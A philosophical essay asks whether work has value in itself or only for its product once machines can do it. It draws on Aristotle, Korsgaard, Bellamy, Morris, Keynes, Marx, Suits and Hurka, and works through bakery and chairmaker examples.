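# Is Work Valuable in Itself or Only for What It Produces? Process and Product in an Automated Economy

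## Valuing work for its product or for the doing of it

Most people work because they need an income, which they earn by producing something others want, such as a meal, a mended road or a diagnosis. Many also care about the company of colleagues or their standing in the town, and some would say they love the work itself. As long as people have to do the work anyway, nobody needs to distinguish these reasons. Automation makes the distinction matter, because a machine may supply the meal without anyone cooking it.

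Suppose a manufacturer offers the owner of a small bakery a machine that mixes, shapes and bakes bread exactly as good as hers, at no extra cost. She might refuse because she fears losing her income, her standing in the town, or the early hours with her two assistants. But suppose her income and standing would stay the same, and she would see her assistants at other times. If she still hesitates, she must believe that something about baking matters beyond the bread and the other benefits it brought her.

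Her choice raises what may be called the substitution question: if a machine supplied the same result and the side benefits came from elsewhere, what would still be lost? The product value of her work is the worth of the bread. Side benefits are useful things that come with taking part but that another activity might also supply, such as routine, company and status. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda drew up a well-known list of them. Anything still lost is process value, the value of doing the activity for its own sake.

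### Work, employment, labour and leisure

Work includes more than employment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* describes employment as an arrangement in which a worker sells labour to an employer, who stands between the worker and the people who ultimately enjoy the goods. The baker works without an employer, as do over half of all workers in regions such as Africa and South Asia, who are self-employed. Volunteers and people who look after their own children or parents also work, without pay. The entry therefore proposes a wider definition, on which people are working whenever they set out to provide something for others to use or enjoy. "Labour" is used more loosely, often to mean the effort that an employee sells, though the political theorist Hannah Arendt used it only for activities that serve recurring physical needs.

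Leisure is valuable only to the person doing it, so nobody can hire a substitute to sunbathe or enjoy a concert. Work, according to the philosopher Raymond Geuss, whose account the entry draws on, aims at "objective" value, which lies in an external product such as a loaf of bread. People can measure this value without knowing who made the product or how. If all the value of baking were of this kind, the baker would have no reason to hesitate over the machine, except perhaps its price.

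### Two distinctions in goodness

In everyday speech, people contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental" value. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) that this pairing conflates two separate contrasts. One is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has because of what it brings about. The other is between intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its own properties, such as roundness, and extrinsic value, which it has because of its relations to other things, such as being loved.

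Something can be valuable for its own sake even when its value depends on its connection to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen could be physically identical, but Kagan suggests that Lincoln's is worth keeping for its own sake because of its history, even if nobody writes with it again. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) makes the same point with mementos. People keep them for their connection to someone they care about, and they value that connection in its own right.

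An activity might have final value only because somebody needs it. Korsgaard wrote that people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Similarly, a baker may value baking as an end, but only because it feeds the town. Its final value would then disappear when the town no longer needed her. Showing that some work has final value therefore doesn't show that this value would survive automation.

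Miles Tucker rejects these examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that they fail on every account of final value their defenders have offered. The pen is supposed to have final value because it was a useful instrument, and it was useful because it brought about something good. Tucker concludes that its value derives from the value of something else and so is not final. He proposes to call it sentimental value instead. One could reply that the pen's value depends only partly on the value of other things. Tucker answers that this would make far too many things finally valuable, since a knife's usefulness also depends only partly on the value of other things, and partly on the shape of its blade.

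Applied to the bakery, Tucker's argument would limit process value to features of baking whose worth doesn't depend on the customers' need, such as the skill it takes. On Korsgaard's and Kagan's view, process value can include the worth of meeting that need. The two sides disagree more about how to classify this worth than about what the baker stands to lose. If she loves the work because people depend on it, the machine threatens something she cares about, however philosophers classify it.

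### Making, doing and finishing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making (*poiesis*), which has an end other than itself, from acting (*praxis*), since good action is its own end. He adds that in a craft, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, while in matters of practical wisdom the reverse is true. This is presumably because a deliberate mistake leaves the craftsman's skill intact, whereas a deliberate wrong is itself a failure of practical wisdom. Baking is making because its end is the loaf, which is in turn a means to feeding somebody. But a baker who gives bread to a family that cannot pay is acting as well as making.

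Aristotle draws a different contrast in the *Metaphysics*, between complete activity (*energeia*) and movement (*kinesis*). His test is partly grammatical. Someone who is seeing something has, at the same moment, already seen it, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and the building ends once the house stands. Learning and losing weight are also movements, while understanding and living well are complete at every moment. The translator Reeve connects this distinction with the one between making and acting. On his reading, exercising a productive skill such as building is an incomplete activity because it is not itself an end.

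Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, has revived the idea to explain midlife crises. He calls activities telic if they aim at an end point that finishes them, and atelic if they do not. One can stop an atelic activity but never complete it. Walking home is telic and going for a walk is atelic, although Aristotle listed walking among the incomplete movements. MIT News quotes Setiya as objecting that lives made up only of projects are "aimed at extinguishing the sources of meaning within them", since each success ends one's involvement with something good. He recommends attending to the atelic side of the same pursuits, such as thinking about philosophy, which can continue after a book is finished.

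For the baker, making the morning's two hundred loaves is telic, because it ends when the loaves are done, while baking is atelic, because it has no built-in end point. A machine can finish the loaves, but it can't do her baking for her, just as it can't take her walk for her.

Antti Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, doubts that the atelic side can matter so much. He thinks its worth depends on the worth of the project it belongs to. An accountant who does complex mathematics to defraud pensioners will find no consolation in the mathematics. A philosopher cannot coherently throw herself into a problem while believing that it makes no difference whether anyone solves it. These are good objections to Setiya, but they apply only partly to the baker. The accountant's aim is worthless, whereas bread for the town is still as good an aim as ever, though the baker's effort is no longer needed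 to achieve it. Kauppinen's examples don't settle whether unnecessary effort towards a worthwhile aim keeps its worth.

He also describes a middle category that suits many kinds of work. Parenting and running a business are never completed, but they serve a value beyond the present moment, such as friendship or good governance, that lasts only as long as people keep the practice going.

### End states and whole histories

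People often put the matter as journey against destination, a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Hurka applies to games and to which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky adds the traveller. A little notation makes it exact. Let s_0 stand for the state of the world at the start, s_T for its state at the end, and the terms between them for the states along the way. A person who cares only about the destination ranks courses of events by

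V(s_T),

so that any two histories with the same final state have the same value. A person for whom the journey can matter ranks them by

V(s_0, ..., s_T),

and may prefer one history to another even though both end in the same place.

Suppose a bakery has flour and empty shelves at three in the morning and two hundred good loaves at seven. In history A, the baker makes the loaves. In history B, the machine makes them while she works at another craft, and by seven she is as tired, skilled and content as she would have been in A. The two histories differ only in what happened before seven, so if the bread is worth 10, V(s_T) gives both a value of 10. Now suppose we also count process value, which is 3 for baking the bread herself and q for the other craft. History A is then worth 13 and history B is worth 10 + q. She loses something real by accepting the machine, but she should still accept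 it if q is greater than 3. For a baker who hates the work, the process value of baking might be −4 instead of 3.

If the final state s_T could include facts such as "these are loaves that she baked", any view about histories could be rewritten as a view about end states, and the contrast would vanish. So s_T must cover only how things stand at the end, including memories and other traces of the past. Lincoln's pen and a physically identical pen then have the same value under V(s_T), and anyone who prefers Lincoln's is taking its history into account.

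Believing in process value also takes more than caring about histories. Someone who adds up the pleasure in every moment considers the whole history, but would not mind if a drug gave the baker the same pleasure without the baking. A believer in process value thinks that two histories can have the same end state and all the same pleasures, yet differ in worth because of what people did in them.

### Four goods of work other than money

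Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four things besides wages that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They defend the list by describing people who have only one of these goods, or all but one. They are concerned with justice and do not ask which of the goods a machine would take away, but their cases make that easier to work out.

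Excellence covers both the growth of a skill and what a person accomplishes with it, such as a fine piece of craftsmanship. Gheaus and Herzog's example is the young Marx, who wrestled with difficult ideas while lonely, unrecognized and unsure whether he would ever contribute anything. The fine piece has product value as an object, and a machine may make one as good. The exercise of the skill is the best candidate for process value on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on work blurs this distinction when it uses bakers and their bread to illustrate Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of goods internal to a practice. A machine can also make bread, so the capacities that bakers extend by making it are a better example.

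Social contribution is mostly product value. A lonely gravedigger can see that people need what he does, though it brings him no company or esteem. Some people who worked in finance before the 2008 crash may have had every good of work except social contribution. If a machine digs the grave, the mourners still have what they need, but the gravedigger loses his part in providing it, and opinions differ on how much that part is worth. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating it, arguing that most people will want work, and the self-realization they find in it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, a loss of contribution would also reduce excellence.

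Community seems to be a side benefit of work. Workers who make cheap decorations may enjoy a great deal of it, although the product is trivial and the task dull. Gheaus and Herzog think that working together is special because it makes each person part of a joint project, but they grant that hobbies and civic groups offer the same good. Recognition also seems to be a side benefit. A comedian can win it with sexist jokes that he does not himself find funny, and honest insurance brokers can miss out on it because their trade has a bad reputation. But the philosopher Axel Honneth holds that work is a necessary setting for one form of recognition, the kind people receive for their achievements. That kind would be hard to give to someone who had achieved nothing.

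The paper's abstract, reproduced on the Diversity Reading List, describes these as goods that people can enjoy "mostly or exclusively in the context of work". The paper's argument supports a weaker claim. Gheaus and Herzog call work a "privileged context" for the goods mainly because most people have to spend so much of their time at work, and they accept that a basic income would greatly weaken the case for distributing the goods through paid jobs. They add in a note that pleasant and respected positions might be scarce in the voluntary sector too.

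In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher, a philosopher who welcomes the end of paid work, distinguishes work for pay from work in the broad sense of human activity generally. He argues that all four goods come from the broad kind. He develops his own skills on an unpaid blog, and his friends find the same goods in sport. Danaher shows convincingly that people can contribute without being paid. But a blog makes a social contribution only if it gives readers something they would otherwise lack, so his argument leaves open whether people could still contribute if nothing needed doing.

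The gap suggests that answers to the substitution question for single jobs do not add up to an answer for a whole economy. A baker who accepts the machine can be useful elsewhere, but not if machines take over every occupation at once. The question also assumes that a machine could supply the same result, which is false wherever part of the result is that a particular person did the work. G. E. Moore's older test for intrinsic value, which asks whether a thing would be good if it existed in complete isolation, is stricter because it removes every relation, including the relation to customers that the substitution question keeps.

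### Why happiness is weak evidence

Defenders of work often point to research on wellbeing. Prolonged unemployment harms physical and mental health, and the Stanford entry on work takes this as a sign that work matters to many people for more than the pay. Oxford Political Review's *Why Work?* cites a 2010 study by Karsten Paul and Bernad Batinic in which employed people reported more structure to their time, more social contact and a stronger sense of collective purpose. It also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Martin Biskup and others, which found that people often feel alert, interested and cheerful at work.

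Danaher can accept all of this, as the article acknowledges. People spend so much of their day at work that many of their good experiences are bound to happen there, and with more free time they might have the same experiences elsewhere. The article doubts that they would and calls for evidence before relying on it, which is a reasonable worry about policy. But structure, contact and company are side benefits of work, and would remain so even if nothing else currently supplied them well.

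The difficulty would remain even if a study held income, routine and company fixed and still found that people were happier on the days they baked. Happiness would then be another product of baking. Someone who values baking for the happiness it causes values it instrumentally, and should be willing to swap it for anything that causes as much. Work can also have process value without making anyone happier. In Gheaus and Herzog's example, the young Marx was lonely and full of doubt. If his struggle with ideas was worthwhile as an end, a survey of his mood would not have detected that value.

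Better evidence would come from people who already have income, companionship and esteem, know that a machine can do their job just as well, and keep working anyway. Even then, they might keep working because they have never learned to do anything else, rather than because the work is worth doing.

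## Bellamy, Morris and Keynes: early plans for voluntary work

Between 1888 and 1930, three writers described societies in which nobody would have to work to avoid going hungry. They agreed that industry could one day supply everyone's needs, but disagreed about what purpose work would then serve. Edward Bellamy treated work as a duty that people should complete early in life. William Morris thought it could be a pleasure and wanted people to keep doing it. John Maynard Keynes saw it largely as a habit that people would be slow to lose.

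### Bellamy's industrial army

In the American novelist Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His host, Dr Leete, explains that the nation is now the only employer and gives everyone the same income. The novel had sold half a million copies by 1891, according to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025), and its admirers formed more than 162 clubs to promote its ideas.

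The nation runs industry on the model of universal military service. People join the "industrial army" at 21 and leave it at 45, although the nation can recall them in an emergency until they are 55. They spend the first three years as common labourers, doing whatever their superiors assign, and then choose a trade or train for a profession.

Since all incomes are equal, the administration cannot use higher pay to draw people into mining, so it adjusts the hours instead. If too few people volunteer for a trade, it shortens the working day there, and if too many do, it lengthens the day. Miners therefore work very short days, while people in light and agreeable trades work the longest. Officials go by the rate of volunteering and have no theory about which jobs are hard. Leete says they would cut a day's work to ten minutes if they had to, and would leave the job undone if even that attracted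 nobody.

Hours here do the job that wages do in a market, but with a drawback that Leete does not mention. Suppose a trade has to supply H hours of labour a day. If each person works h hours, it needs H/h workers, so every cut in h also raises the number of volunteers required. The administration has to find a day length at which

N(h) = H/h,

where N(h) is the number of people willing to work a day of that length. A post that one person could fill in eight hours would take 48 people at ten minutes each, and all 48 would have to learn the job. That might do for sweeping a yard, but it would be a poor way to staff a skilled job that almost nobody likes.

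In Bellamy's plan, people choose their trade freely but must serve. Anyone who is able to work and persistently refuses is put in solitary confinement on bread and water until he consents. Bellamy gives people who cannot work the same income as everyone else, on the ground that they are human beings too. But able-bodied people cannot decline work and keep their livelihood, so their labour is not voluntary.

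Bellamy places nearly all the value of work in its product. His character Leete grants that labour is often inspiring, but calls it "a necessary duty to be discharged" before people can turn to the intellectual and social pursuits that matter most. Men look forward to retiring at forty-five as boys once looked forward to turning twenty-one. To keep them diligent until then, the industrial army awards badges of iron, silver and gilt, and lets the higher grades choose their tasks first. Leete says that for most people, rank in the army is the only social distinction. A machine that did all the work would give Bellamy's citizens the leisure they wait for but remove their main source of public honour, though the sporting contests between guilds might replace some of it.

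### Morris's three hopes

In *Looking Backward*, his June 1889 review of Bellamy's novel, the English designer, poet and socialist William Morris compared Bellamy's society to "a huge standing army, tightly drilled". He could not believe that a man of forty-five would be glad to change all his habits at once. He mainly objected that Bellamy had tried to reduce the amount of labour rather than the pain in it. Morris doubted that machinery would reduce the amount, because he thought people had always spent about as much energy as they could and had met each new power over nature with new desires. He also thought Bellamy had worried needlessly about what could replace the fear of starvation as an incentive, since the true incentive was "pleasure in the work itself".

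In an earlier lecture, Morris had argued that work is worth doing when it gives people three hopes: of rest, of a product and of pleasure in the work itself. The rest must be long enough to enjoy and free of anxiety. The product must be worth having, which ruled out much of what Victorian factories made. The pleasure comes from using one's mind and body to make something, guided by memory and imagination. He called work without any of these hopes "slaves' work."

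The hope of product corresponds to product value. Rest makes work bearable. The hope of pleasure comes closest to process value, since Morris seems to have meant more than a pleasant feeling. His worker enjoys making a thing that he feels will exist because he is working at it and wills it. Morris added in *The Aims of Art* that the pleasure grows with the freedom and individuality of the work.

Morris also said in the lecture that labour must serve some obviously useful end to be attractive, unless people take it up as a pastime. This condition matters a good deal for automation. He put usefulness first, but also asked for a short day, pleasant surroundings and variety, and suggested that a person could easily practise three crafts. His view is therefore close to Korsgaard's view that people can value a thing for its own sake on the condition that it is useful.

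Morris put these ideas into his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), whose narrator visits a future England without money or wages. In the chapter *On the Lack of Incentive to Labour in a Communist Society*, an old man named Hammond tells him how people decide what to mechanise. They use machines for work that would be irksome by hand and do without them wherever handwork is a pleasure. When a job proves too disagreeable, they sometimes give it up and go without the product. Hammond admits that some work is pleasant only because it brings honour or has become a habit, but he says most work gives "conscious sensuous pleasure" because the people who do it are artists. His neighbours have begun to fear that they will run out of work.

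Bellamy reviewed the novel in his own newspaper in 1891, praising its poetry but wishing that Morris had been more definite about economics. The complaint was reasonable, because Hammond says that people make only what they need but does not explain how they find out what is needed or who steps in when too few of them enjoy a necessary trade. Under Bellamy's rule about hours, an administrator at least knows what to do next.

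### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a forecast rather than a plan. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. If these countries avoided major wars and large increases in population, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from the need to feel superior to others. He thought only the second kind might be insatiable, so most people would eventually turn their energies to something other than getting richer.

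In the essay, Keynes presents the fifteen-hour week mainly as a way to share out a shrinking supply of work, though writers often cite it as his estimate of how much work would still be necessary. He expected that "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented", because evolution and custom had trained people to strive. Society would therefore divide the remaining work as widely as possible, and three hours a day would be enough to satisfy most people's old instincts. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" without some such arrangement, and pointed to the rich of his own day, most of whom he thought had failed to use their freedom well.

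On this account, people keep working because they would be unhappy if they stopped. Work has instrumental value because it relieves restlessness, and it would lose that value if people learned to live well without it. Keynes hoped that they would learn, and that in the meantime they would experiment with what he called the arts of life.

Keynes most wanted them to lose the habit of "purposiveness", by which he meant caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality or its immediate effects. The purposive man, he wrote, does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, or really only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. A person who ranks courses of events by their end state, V(s_T), can at least enjoy that state when it arrives. The purposive man keeps moving T further into the future, so he never enjoys the value that was supposed to justify his effort.

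Keynes objected to only some kinds of aim. He thought people would have to live by avarice and caution for another century, since nothing else could bring about abundance. He also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic purposes for others after one's own needs were met. Nor does his criticism apply to a baker who cares about today's bread and about kneading it well. But he most admired people who took "direct enjoyment in things", and he compared them to the lilies of the field, which do not toil. Morris would have asked why they could not take the same enjoyment in making things.

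Keynes's forecast about wealth has held up better than his forecast about leisure. A commentary for Project Syndicate, written in 2014 or earlier, reported that developed countries were about as rich as he expected. But most workers still averaged about 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s, though holidays were longer. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (2024), called the prediction "far off the mark".

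These figures fit Morris's guess that people would respond to greater productive power with new desires, and Keynes's remark about the wish to outdo one's neighbours. They are poor evidence that people love their work, because most employees need the income and few can choose to do their job for only fifteen hours a week.

### Marx on freedom and on labour as a want

Karl Marx took both sides of the dispute between Bellamy and Morris before either of them wrote about it. A passage in *Capital Vol. III*, which Marx drafted in the mid-1860s, is close to the view of Bellamy's Dr Leete. It places the "realm of freedom" beyond material production. In Marx's account, people will always have to struggle with nature to meet their needs. They can be free within that struggle only to the extent that they control production together and carry it out with the least effort, in conditions worthy of human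 beings. The development of human powers as "an end in itself" begins beyond that struggle and depends above all on a shorter working day.

But Karl Marx, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), looked forward to a higher phase of communism in which labour would be "not only a means of life but life's prime want". This is much closer to Morris's view, and it recalls Marx's notes of 1844, which describe the satisfaction of producing something another person needs.

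Commentators disagree about whether the two statements conflict. The philosopher G. A. Cohen found the *Capital* passage gloomy and took it to mean that necessary labour would always be unsatisfying. Jan Kandiyali disagrees with three scholars who deny that the passage marks a change in Marx's views, but he does not accept the usual account of the change either. Marx wrote the hopeful sentence about ten years after the *Capital* passage, so he did not simply lose faith in labour as he aged.

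One way to reconcile them is to say that an activity can be both a means and an end. The *Critique* allows for this with the phrase "not only a means". Necessary work could then be satisfying without being fully free, because people would have to do it whether they liked it or not. This removes the outright contradiction, but it does not explain why people should do such work with the least expenditure of energy if they want it so much.

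The *Critique* fits badly with one possible reading of Marx, that he wanted to minimise necessary labour so that people would have more time for labour of their own choosing, although that position would be consistent. In the earlier phase of communism that Marx describes there, workers receive goods in proportion to the hours they have worked. Society can drop this rule only when production is abundant and people want to work anyway, so at least part of what they want to do must be the work that supplies the goods. The two passages are therefore still in tension. If machines supplied the goods, the tension would largely disappear, because labour could be life's prime want without anyone depending on it.

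### Who does the unpleasant work

Bellamy gives the most complete answer to how hard and dangerous jobs would be filled. Short hours attract volunteers to hard trades, and the administration can declare a dangerous but necessary job "extra hazardous" so that young men will compete for the honour of doing it. If volunteers still run short, the administration can send common labourers or draft workers from elsewhere. The voluntary system therefore relies on a reserve of people in their early twenties who may not refuse the work.

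Morris relied on machines, short spells, frequent changes of task and volunteers who would take pride in rough work, rather than on conscripts. If a job was still a torment, he would leave it undone, because its product could not be worth the suffering. This is persuasive for luxuries but much less so for clearing sewers or nursing people with infectious diseases, because others fall ill when that work isn't done. Morris would need either Bellamy's draft or some extra reward for volunteers, and the society in *News from Nowhere* has no wages to provide one.

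Keynes said little about unpleasant jobs. Sharing the remaining work widely would keep each person's portion of them small only if people shared each kind of work as well as the total hours. Otherwise, some people would spend their fifteen-hour week working in the sewers while others taught music.

Better machines make this problem easier for all three, since the irksome jobs are the ones that everyone would be glad to hand over.

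### When machines also do the pleasant work better

Morris's rule depends only on whether people enjoy doing a task by hand. Taken literally, it would stay the same even if machines came to do the enjoyable tasks better, so a chairmaker who loved her craft would keep making chairs by hand. But the people who use her chairs would then have worse ones than machines could make.

Suppose a handmade chair is worth 8 to its user and a machine-made one is worth 10, while making a chair has a process value of 3 for the maker. If she makes it, the total is 11. If the machine makes it and she takes up another craft with process value q, the total is 10 + q. Handwork gives the higher total only if q is less than 1, yet Morris's rule would keep it in every case, because making the chair is a pleasure. The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses, since the maker gets the 3 and the user gives up the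 2. The user of a chair may gladly accept such a small loss for the maker's sake. But a patient could die from a worse medical diagnosis, and no doctor's enjoyment would justify that. Any present-day rule for dividing tasks between people and machines has to deal with this conflict between the worker's enjoyment and the user's interests.

However, users might prefer the handmade chair. In *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888), Morris noticed a growing fashion for handmade goods, even plain ones such as cloth spun by hand and woven without power. For such buyers, being made by a person is part of the product, and no machine can supply that. Their taste would protect some crafts, but probably not every kind of work that people enjoy, since few patients would prefer a worse diagnosis because a human made it.

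Hammond's reasons for not fearing a shortage of work also weaken in a world of superior machines. He expects people to work more slowly and to higher standards, since nobody enjoys producing work that does them no credit, and he thinks art and science can never run out. People could still paint and investigate, but they would find it harder to take credit for work that a machine could surpass in a moment, and harder to believe that anyone needed it.

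The chairmaker could still enjoy her skill, and this particular chair would still exist because she made it. But she would lack the obvious usefulness that Morris thought labour needed. His exception for pastimes would then have to cover almost everything people did. The hope of pleasure would have to make work worth doing without the hope of a product anyone needed.

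## Suits's Utopia: games when nothing needs doing

In *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world in which machines supplied every want and people could work only as a pastime, in effect applying the substitution question to every job at once. He argued that people in this world would have nothing left to do but play games, and that this would be the ideal human life.

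Suits wrote the book as a dialogue led by the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works, and who starves in winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. His Grasshopper tells his disciples about a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing an elaborate game while believing they are going about their ordinary affairs. In the dream, anyone who becomes convinced that they are playing a game ceases to exist. Mitchell recounts in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that the disciples puzzle over the dream after the Grasshopper's death, until he comes back to life and explains it as a vision of Utopia.

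### A house for the asking

In Suits's Utopia, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) retells it, anyone who wants a house only has to think about it, and mind-reading machines build it. People enjoy perfect health and have all the company they want. Nobody has to do one thing to get another.

Suits saw a difficulty in this, because effort needs a goal and Utopians already have everything they might aim for. He concluded that they would need an activity in which they work towards a goal but which they value for its own sake, and he thought only games met this description. One Utopian decides to build houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Others might do scientific research although nobody needs the results. In Suits's view, they are all playing games.

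The claim that only games would remain is too strong. People could also listen to music or talk with friends, and neither requires an unmet need or an artificial obstacle. Suits also assumed that willing companions would be as plentiful as material goods, but neither wealth nor mental health guarantees that a tennis partner will want to play this afternoon.

### The definition of a game

Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He was answering Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his main example of things that share no single feature. His full definition has three elements, which golf illustrates.

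The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that people can describe and bring about without playing the game. In golf, it is having a ball in a hole. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not walk down the fairway and drop the ball in by hand. The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer accepts clubs and bunkers because she wants to play golf, which requires them.

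The third element separates games from hardship. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine uses an inefficient method, but he would gladly give it up, so he is not playing. The Utopian carpenter's method is equally inefficient, but he would refuse a machine.

Suits tested the need for rules with a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who live in the town of Rien-à-faire ("nothing to do"). They despise artificial restrictions and cheat at everything until they decide that the only game left is a fight to the death. Even then they accept a rule by agreeing not to start before dawn.

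### Why difficulty might be good

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka and Tasioulas take opposite views of why games are worth playing. Hurka thinks playing good games has final value, though he does not accept that games are the supreme good. He uses Suits's definition to explain that value. The rules of a good game make its goal hard to reach, and Hurka believes difficult activities are good as such.

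Hurka starts from the ordinary idea of achievement. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement, unless a disability makes it hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Hurka thinks difficulty explains most of these differences.

He then draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an "experience machine" that could stimulate the brain to give someone the pleasure of any activity. A user might believe that she was climbing Everest or discovering a cure for cancer while doing neither. If her life is less than ideal although it feels wonderful, something besides pleasure must matter. Hurka suggests that she lacks a rational connection to reality. In belief, this connection is knowledge, which requires true beliefs based on evidence rather than luck, and in action it is achievement, which requires reaching a goal in the world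 and having had good reason to expect to reach it.

The thought experiment supports the value of contact with reality better than the value of difficulty, since someone who really ties her shoelace has also changed the world as she intended. People might also refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they have. So Hurka needs a further reason to think that harder goals are better, and he finds it in the structure of complex tasks.

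Nozick's machine gives people the feeling of having built a house but no actual house, while the technology in Utopia provides a real house that nobody had to build. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, compares this technology to another of Nozick's inventions, the "result machine". The Utopian carpenter uses neither machine and overcomes real difficulties to build a real house, so by Hurka's standard he has achieved something.

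The lusory attitude adds a second good. A professional can play golf only for the money, but Utopians have no use for money and would accept the rules because they make the game hard. Hurka holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is a further good. Benevolence, for example, is good because it is love of other people's happiness. A Utopian golfer does something difficult and also loves it for its difficulty.

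Hurka concludes that the value of a game is "entirely one of process rather than product, journey rather than destination". A person who ranks histories only by V(s_T) would value golf only for the balls ending up in holes. The goal matters because it gives the golfer something difficult to do, whether or not it has any worth of its own. Aristotle assumed that an activity aimed at an external goal must be worth less than that goal. Hurka thinks that Marx rejected this assumption, and that people who kept labouring after scarcity ended would in effect be playing a game of material production.

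### Seven goals

To show how complexity adds value, Hurka offers a simple model, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Each goal that a person achieves without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal that she achieved as a means to it:

value of a goal = 1 + number of goals achieved as means to it.

Seven unrelated goals are therefore worth 7 units. Suppose the seven goals instead form a hierarchy, with one at the top, two below it as means, and two more below each of those. The four lowest goals are then worth 1 unit each, the middle goals 3 each and the top goal 7, for a total of 17. The person achieves seven goals in both cases, so the extra 10 units come from how the goals fit together. Hurka's process value also depends partly on success, because if bad luck spoils the top goal at the last moment, its 7 units are lost and the total falls to 10.

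Hurka's model extends easily to machines that take over part of a task, though he does not apply it to them himself. Suppose the baker's top goal is to have good bread on the shelves by seven. She needs a well-risen dough and a hot oven. For the dough, she refreshes the starter and weighs the ingredients, and for the oven, she splits the wood and lays the fire. If a machine takes over those four lowest tasks, only the goals she still achieves herself count.

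| Goals | Baker does everything | Machine does the four lowest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal (one) | 7 | 3 |
| Middle goals (two) | 3 + 3 | 1 + 1 |
| Lowest goals (four) | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 5 |

The four tasks are worth only 4 units on their own, but losing them lowers her total by 12 because they also added to the value of every goal above them. The figure depends on what counts as a task. If running the machine is a skilled task that both the dough and the oven depend on, her total is 9 rather than 5. Hurka would also give less weight to tasks that all repeat the same movement, so handing over pure drudgery might lower her total very little.

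She can recover the loss by using the time she has saved to complete two of these smaller projects as means to a larger goal, such as supplying a festival. She again has a hierarchy of seven goals, with four worth 1, two worth 3 and one worth 7, for a total of 17. Partial automation therefore need not reduce achievement, as long as some larger goal remains for people to pursue. In Suits's Utopia, machines could reach every goal, however large, so the carpenter keeps his 17 units only because he has adopted a rule against using the machines.

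Hurka thinks even the carpenter would miss something. If two activities are equally difficult and only one of them brings about something good, he counts that one as better in itself as well as in its effects. This is why he thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Utopians could go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but if pushing a button would produce the food or cure the disease, they would never have the good of really feeding or curing anyone. Hurka still thinks a Utopia without this good could be better on balance than any world in which people have to work. Some philosophers go further than he does and hold that work is hardly worth doing unless it answers a real need.

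### Tasioulas on play

Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, contends that play, rather than achievement, is the primary good in games. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, sets out the argument in detail. Many games have little to do with achievement, as when a pensioner enjoys a weekly game of bingo, children play blind man's buff, or factory workers kick a ball about in their lunch break. Tasioulas complains of "the invasion of play by the rhetoric of achievement" and thinks that Hurka has defended games in the spirit of the work ethic.

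Tasioulas's main counterexample is Joe, who devotes his life to counting blades of grass. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day and remembers the totals for a whole year's lawns. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it. He accepts his strict rules for the sake of the activity and becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur, so by Hurka's standard he has achieved a great deal. Tasioulas thinks his feats are worthless. But if Joe counted grass for fun, on a few days a year, with friends and an annual festival, his skill would begin to look like a real achievement. Tasioulas infers that difficulty has value only within an activity that is worthwhile for some other reason. He thinks games are usually worthwhile because they are a form of play.

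This would change the verdict on the Utopian carpenter. A carpenter who built for twelve hours a day, with no pleasure and no use for the house, would resemble Joe, no matter how many units his hierarchy of goals contained.

Michael Ridge agrees with Tasioulas that achievement needs some other value to support it, but denies that this value must be play. A jaded footballer who plays only for his salary is not playing in the ordinary sense, but his skill may still be worth something because it keeps him fit or because his passes are beautiful. Sometimes achievement also makes play more valuable. When a chess player wins with an elegant combination, her delight in the game is better because she is delighting in a worthwhile achievement. Ridge adds that hardly anyone takes up chess just to achieve something. People are more likely to want an engaging challenge, which they can have even if they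 lose.

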